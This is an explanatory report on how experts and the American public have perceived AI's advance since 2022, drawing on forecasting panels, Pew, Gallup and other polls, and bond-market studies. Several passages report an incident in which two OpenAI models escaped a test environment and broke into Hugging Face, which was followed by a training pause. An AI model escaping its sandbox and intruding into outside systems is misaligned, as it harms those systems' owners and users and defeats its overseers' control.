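Most experts expect change somewhere between the slow-change and rupture views. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. In results published in 2025, the median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car. The experts gave a 32 percent chance that it would at least match a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

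The comparison with electricity concerns the size of AI's effects, not how quickly they arrive. American electrification took more than fifty years. If AI has a similar impact between 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 2040, the change will have happened about three times as fast. Someone who was 30 at the start would see nearly all of it before turning 50.

The panel's nearer forecasts are less dramatic. The median expert expected AI to assist about 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, while members of the public expected about 10 percent. In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were a 20 percent chance that technological progress worldwide would accelerate dramatically within two years, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty. Most of the researchers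 evidently expected the acceleration to take longer than it does in *AI 2027*.

These panels have underestimated AI before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to move the panels' dates for new capabilities earlier, but a weaker reason to change their forecasts for society, because AI can reach that standard without anyone outside mathematics changing how they work.

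## How people have perceived AI's advance since 2022

Some people who follow AI closely are surprised by how ordinary its advance feels. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel remarked on "how normal the slow takeoff feels". He said the idea of investing 1 percent of GDP in AI would once have seemed a bigger deal. In the United States, 1 percent of GDP is about $300 billion a year, or more than $2,000 per household, though households don't pay it directly.

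Sutskever gave two reasons: people get used to things quickly, and the change was still abstract. They saw news of companies announcing dollar amounts, but in his words "it's not really felt in any other way so far".

If people are calm because they adapt quickly, they may stay calm as AI's effects grow, but if they are calm because AI hasn't affected them yet, their calm should end when it starts to change their work and income. Patel suggested that the average person would notice little difference even during a singularity. Sutskever disagreed, because he expects strong economic forces to spread AI and people to feel the effects "very strongly". He also found it confusing that AI models did so well on hard tests while having so little economic impact.

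### Heavy users and everyone else

A month later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that he could see little of AI's progress when he wasn't working on it (*Import AI 438*, 2025). He described looking after a newborn baby in a town with no drones or delivery robots, while his social media feeds still consisted mostly of photographs, jokes and news. One day, while his family slept, he asked Anthropic's coding agent to build a simulation of predators and prey. In about five minutes he had a program like one that had taken him several weeks a decade earlier, when he was learning to code. He spent hours adding to it.

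Clark thought people needed time, curiosity and access to good systems to see what AI could do, and that most people only asked it everyday questions, such as how to roast a turkey. He predicted that by the summer of 2026 many people who worked with the best systems would feel they lived in "a parallel world". But he expected the change to feel "somewhat ghostly" even to them, because most of it would happen inside computers.

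His own week suggests that expertise alone doesn't make the change feel dramatic. He knew as much on his walks around town as he did at his computer, but he was amazed only when he was using AI.

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, gave a much more urgent warning in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus and nearly everyone else thought they were overreacting. He wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job, and that he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find the app built and tested. He thought most people were calm partly because they used free chatbots that were more than a year behind the paid ones.

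Shumer's essay drew more than 80 million views within days, according to Losey's *Something Big Is Happening*, although a view may be only a glance. In a reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer's company sells AI tools, so he had something to gain from the alarm.

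Shumer expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to go through what programmers have gone through, within one to five years by the estimates he cites. This is the weakest step in his argument. Programmers and AI agents can find out in seconds whether code runs, and agents can then fix their own mistakes, but a mistake in a contract may stay hidden for years. His timetable also fits badly with his comparison to the pandemic, which changed daily life in about three weeks.

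Axios' *The three realities of AI* (April 2026) divided people into power users, doubters and resisters. Andrej Karpathy, who had expected AI's economic effects to be gradual, said he now spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of AI agents. He thought many people still judged AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. That explanation fits the resisters less well because, according to Axios, they understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A better demonstration would probably not change their minds.

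### Altman and the singularity

Sam Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had also written that "we are in the Singularity". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas OpenAI's models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and the company could shut them down.

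Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave a fuller rebuttal in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argued that Vernor Vinge's definition of the singularity has two parts, and that current AI meets neither. First, the machine must improve itself repeatedly. A language model's internal settings are fixed after training, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Second, machine intelligence must surpass human intelligence. They think this makes no sense, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others any child can do, and no single scale includes both.

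Their first argument is weaker than it looks. I. J. Good's original version of the intelligence explosion needed only a machine that could design a better machine, and a model with fixed settings could help do that. Riemer and Peter accept that AI models already generate training data and write code, but point out that people still start and direct the process. Whether AI is improving itself therefore depends on how much of that work people still do, which can change gradually. Their second argument is a good reason to distrust any exact date for when AI will overtake people. It is a weaker reason to feel reassured about the effects, because a machine that fails at some tasks a child can do could still do most paid work.

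Neither side was describing how life felt. Altman thinks the singularity can begin while daily life still seems normal, so the fact that life seemed normal in July 2026 was not evidence against his view. The drawback of this view, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, is that people could treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

### Concern and excitement in the polls

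The longest series of comparable polls comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

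| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Pew carried out the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one in the summer of 2023. The share of respondents who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 points between the two surveys. It has barely changed since, although AI systems improved far more in the following three years than in those eight months. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18 to 9 percent over the whole period.

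People may have formed an opinion of AI when they first heard about chatbots and then stopped updating it. Their sense of what is normal may also have shifted with the technology, as it does with the weather. But the question itself could also produce the flat line, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

Although average concern is flat, since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Both changes are probably too large to be sampling error. In 2021 the young were the most excited group, consistent with Douglas Adams's joke that people find new technology exciting when they are young and unnatural when they are older. By 2026 only 11 percent of them were mainly excited, down from 25 percent.

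Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports almost the same share, 64 percent, in an AP-NORC poll published in October. The break-in at Hugging Face and public calls from AI company leaders for a slowdown came between the two polls. The polls can't rule out that these events changed some people's minds, because they offered different answers. In Pew's survey 16 percent said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. Still, the two results give no sign of a sharp rise in the share who think AI is moving too fast.

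Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). People in those countries can mostly use the same chatbots, so the technology alone can't explain Americans' greater concern.

### How seldom people bring AI up themselves

Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. From January to July 2026, AI never had its own line in the results. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, rounded to 0 percent every month except April, when it reached 1 percent. In July, 28 percent of the 1,200 people interviewed named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the cost of living.

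Gallup may have counted some people's concerns about AI under other categories, such as jobs, but only 1 percent named unemployment in July. The July interviews also ended on the 19th, just before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in. For comparison, in the *AI 2027* scenario, a fifth of Americans call AI the most important problem in October 2027.

Pollsters who bring up the danger themselves get very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents to a poll from the end of September were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Both results can be true because someone may sincerely answer that AI could end humanity and then not think about it again for a month. A historian would imagine a frightened country from the Quinnipiac poll alone, but might conclude from Gallup's list alone that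 the country had hardly heard of AI.

People are also more likely to expect AI to harm others than to harm themselves. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs within 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. But Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the questions cover different periods and many older workers will have retired within 20 years. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent expected AI to affect society negatively, while 31 percent expected it to affect them negatively.

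### What people compare AI to

Polls with fixed answers can miss changes in how people picture a technology. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp therefore asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___" for *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 12,933 people through an online platform between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The comparisons included a tool, a library, a brain, a friend, a thief and a god.

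The researchers used a language model to measure how human each metaphor made AI sound:

score = log(probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

For "AI is a teacher", the model compares how likely "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher" are in ordinary English. The first is more likely, so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. A similar method measured warmth, or how friendly and trustworthy the metaphor made AI sound.

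Over the period of the study, Americans' perceptions of AI as human-like rose by 34 percent and as warm by 41 percent. Pew found almost no change in concern between its 2023 and 2024 surveys, so Americans seem to have started picturing AI as friendlier without becoming less worried about it. This is roughly what one would expect as a machine becomes familiar at home, since people can like the chatbot on their phone and still fear what AI will do to the country.

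The study has some weaknesses as evidence about the whole public. The participants matched the population in age, sex, education and ethnicity, but people who take online surveys for money probably encounter AI more than most. The researchers surveyed different people each month, so they could not track how any individual's view changed. The data end in August 2024, before the coding agents that astonished Clark and Shumer.

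### What bond investors seem to expect

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour may show what they expect even if they never mention AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues, as they first did in 2023, that the prospect of transformative AI should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and even less if they expect to be dead, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings.

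A standard formula in economics expresses this:

r = ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, p is the yearly chance that AI kills everyone, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, p is zero and g is 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If g rises to 30 percent, the interest rate rises to 31 percent.

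Long-term rates were far below that in 2025, when 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5 percent. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly.

How much this rules out depends on how likely investors think transformative AI is. Suppose they believe growth will stay at 2 percent for twenty years and may then jump to 30 percent for ten. With the numbers above, a 30-year bond would have these yields:

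| Chance of the jump in growth | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

Investors price a thirty-year bond by averaging what it would be worth to them in each possible future. It would be worth almost nothing to them in a boom, so a 10 percent chance of one lowers the price by only about 9 percent and raises the annual yield by just 0.3 percentage points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't confidently expect a boom, but many could still give it a 10 percent chance.

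There are other reasons to be cautious about inferring people's expectations of AI from interest rates. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone can profit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates for reasons unrelated to AI.

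Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these problems by looking at short periods. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited wealth, as less likely.

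Yields could fall even if every new model brought transformative AI closer, because they respond only to what investors didn't already expect. An impressive model could lower them if investors had expected an even better one. The study also covered few releases, and other economic news in the same weeks may have affected yields. Repeating it with the models of 2025 and 2026 would be useful.

Share prices have sometimes reacted more sharply. Shumer wrote that software companies lost $1 trillion in value in one week around the time of his essay. Investors can think that AI will ruin particular companies without expecting it to speed up the whole economy.

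### Drama and routine in 2026

Some people found AI frightening in 2026. Axios reported that gunfire had hit an Indianapolis legislator's home and that someone had left a note there opposing data centres. In April police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Altman, who had predicted a "manageable" transition less than a year before, wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He said the world was seeing the largest change to society in a long time, perhaps ever.

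The tension increased after the summer's security incidents. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. In early October current and former employees of AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk, according to the Texas broadcaster KSAT. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from the second half of September. By November Alexandr Wang of Meta was warning that superintelligence "is arriving".

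Yet the usual signs of a national emergency were missing, at least until the summer of 2026. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the share of Americans telling Gallup that economic conditions were getting better fell from 61 percent in February 2020 to 47 percent in March and 22 percent in the first half of April. In 2026 it fell less, from 33 percent in January to 20 percent in May, then recovered to 28 percent in July. Mentions of fuel prices rose and fell over roughly the same months, so fuel prices are a likelier explanation than AI.

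The American unemployment rate was about 4.4 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 3.6 percent when ChatGPT came out. A rise of less than a percentage point in three years could easily have causes other than AI, including the high interest rates of that period. The rate is also far below the 18 percent in Freddie deBoer's proposed bet.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They had estimated a relative decline of 13 percent in the first version of their study, a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Companies may have stopped hiring beginners partly for other reasons, such as having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Other people could easily miss a slowdown in hiring, because they don't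 see coworkers lose their jobs.

In an Axios-Generation Lab poll that the company SmarterX cites, 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. A small number of layoffs can make the danger feel close to this many people. If each person knows a hundred others and the losses are scattered at random, only about 0.3 percent of people need to have lost a job for 27 percent to have lost one or know someone who has. People may also be wrong about why an employer let someone go.

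For most users, daily life with chatbots has been fairly undramatic. In Pew's February survey, half of American adults used chatbots, and a quarter used them every day. About six in ten users said chatbots made them more productive, but nearly three-quarters said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, and about as many said the same of their relationships. This is some of the best available evidence on how AI feels to ordinary users, although people are often poor judges of what makes them happy.

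Some of AI's spread is hard to notice. In July 2026, one in ten webpages in a random sample of 10,000 showed signs that AI had written or heavily edited them, according to Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup*. In the February survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they did.

### Why some groups find it more dramatic

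People's use of AI explains whether they notice the change better than it explains whether they fear it. Programmers who hand whole projects to AI agents describe a sharp change in their working lives, while people who ask a chatbot for recipes mostly don't. But younger adults have used chatbots more than older ones from the start, and in 2023 they were the least worried age group. Their concern has risen since then, and something other than use must have caused the increase.

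Worry about work is the most likely explanation for young adults' growing concern about AI. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, while the youngest workers in exposed occupations were falling behind. People aged 50 to 64, most of whom already had established careers, became less concerned in the same years. But the timing doesn't prove that weak hiring caused the worry, since young adults also told Pew that AI would make creativity and human connection harder to find. Fear for their own jobs also can't explain why 59 percent of people over 65, most of whom have retired, are more concerned than excited.

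In Pew's 2024 survey, AI experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country. But The Next Web (2026) reports that 44 percent of the public expected good results in medical care, where people can easily picture a benefit. Experts may be more hopeful because they understand AI better, but they also tend to have well-paid jobs in a growing industry. Their optimism is little evidence of how dramatic they find the change, since Altman is hopeful and calls it perhaps the largest in history.

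Politics matters about as much as age. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the September YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Differences in contact with dangerous AI are unlikely to explain these gaps. Some people were probably answering partly as supporters or opponents of President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down.

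Much of the drama people report also concerns the future. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP he could picture a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He worried that they would take his job and didn't think he could do anything about it, but the trucks had not yet arrived and he still had his job.
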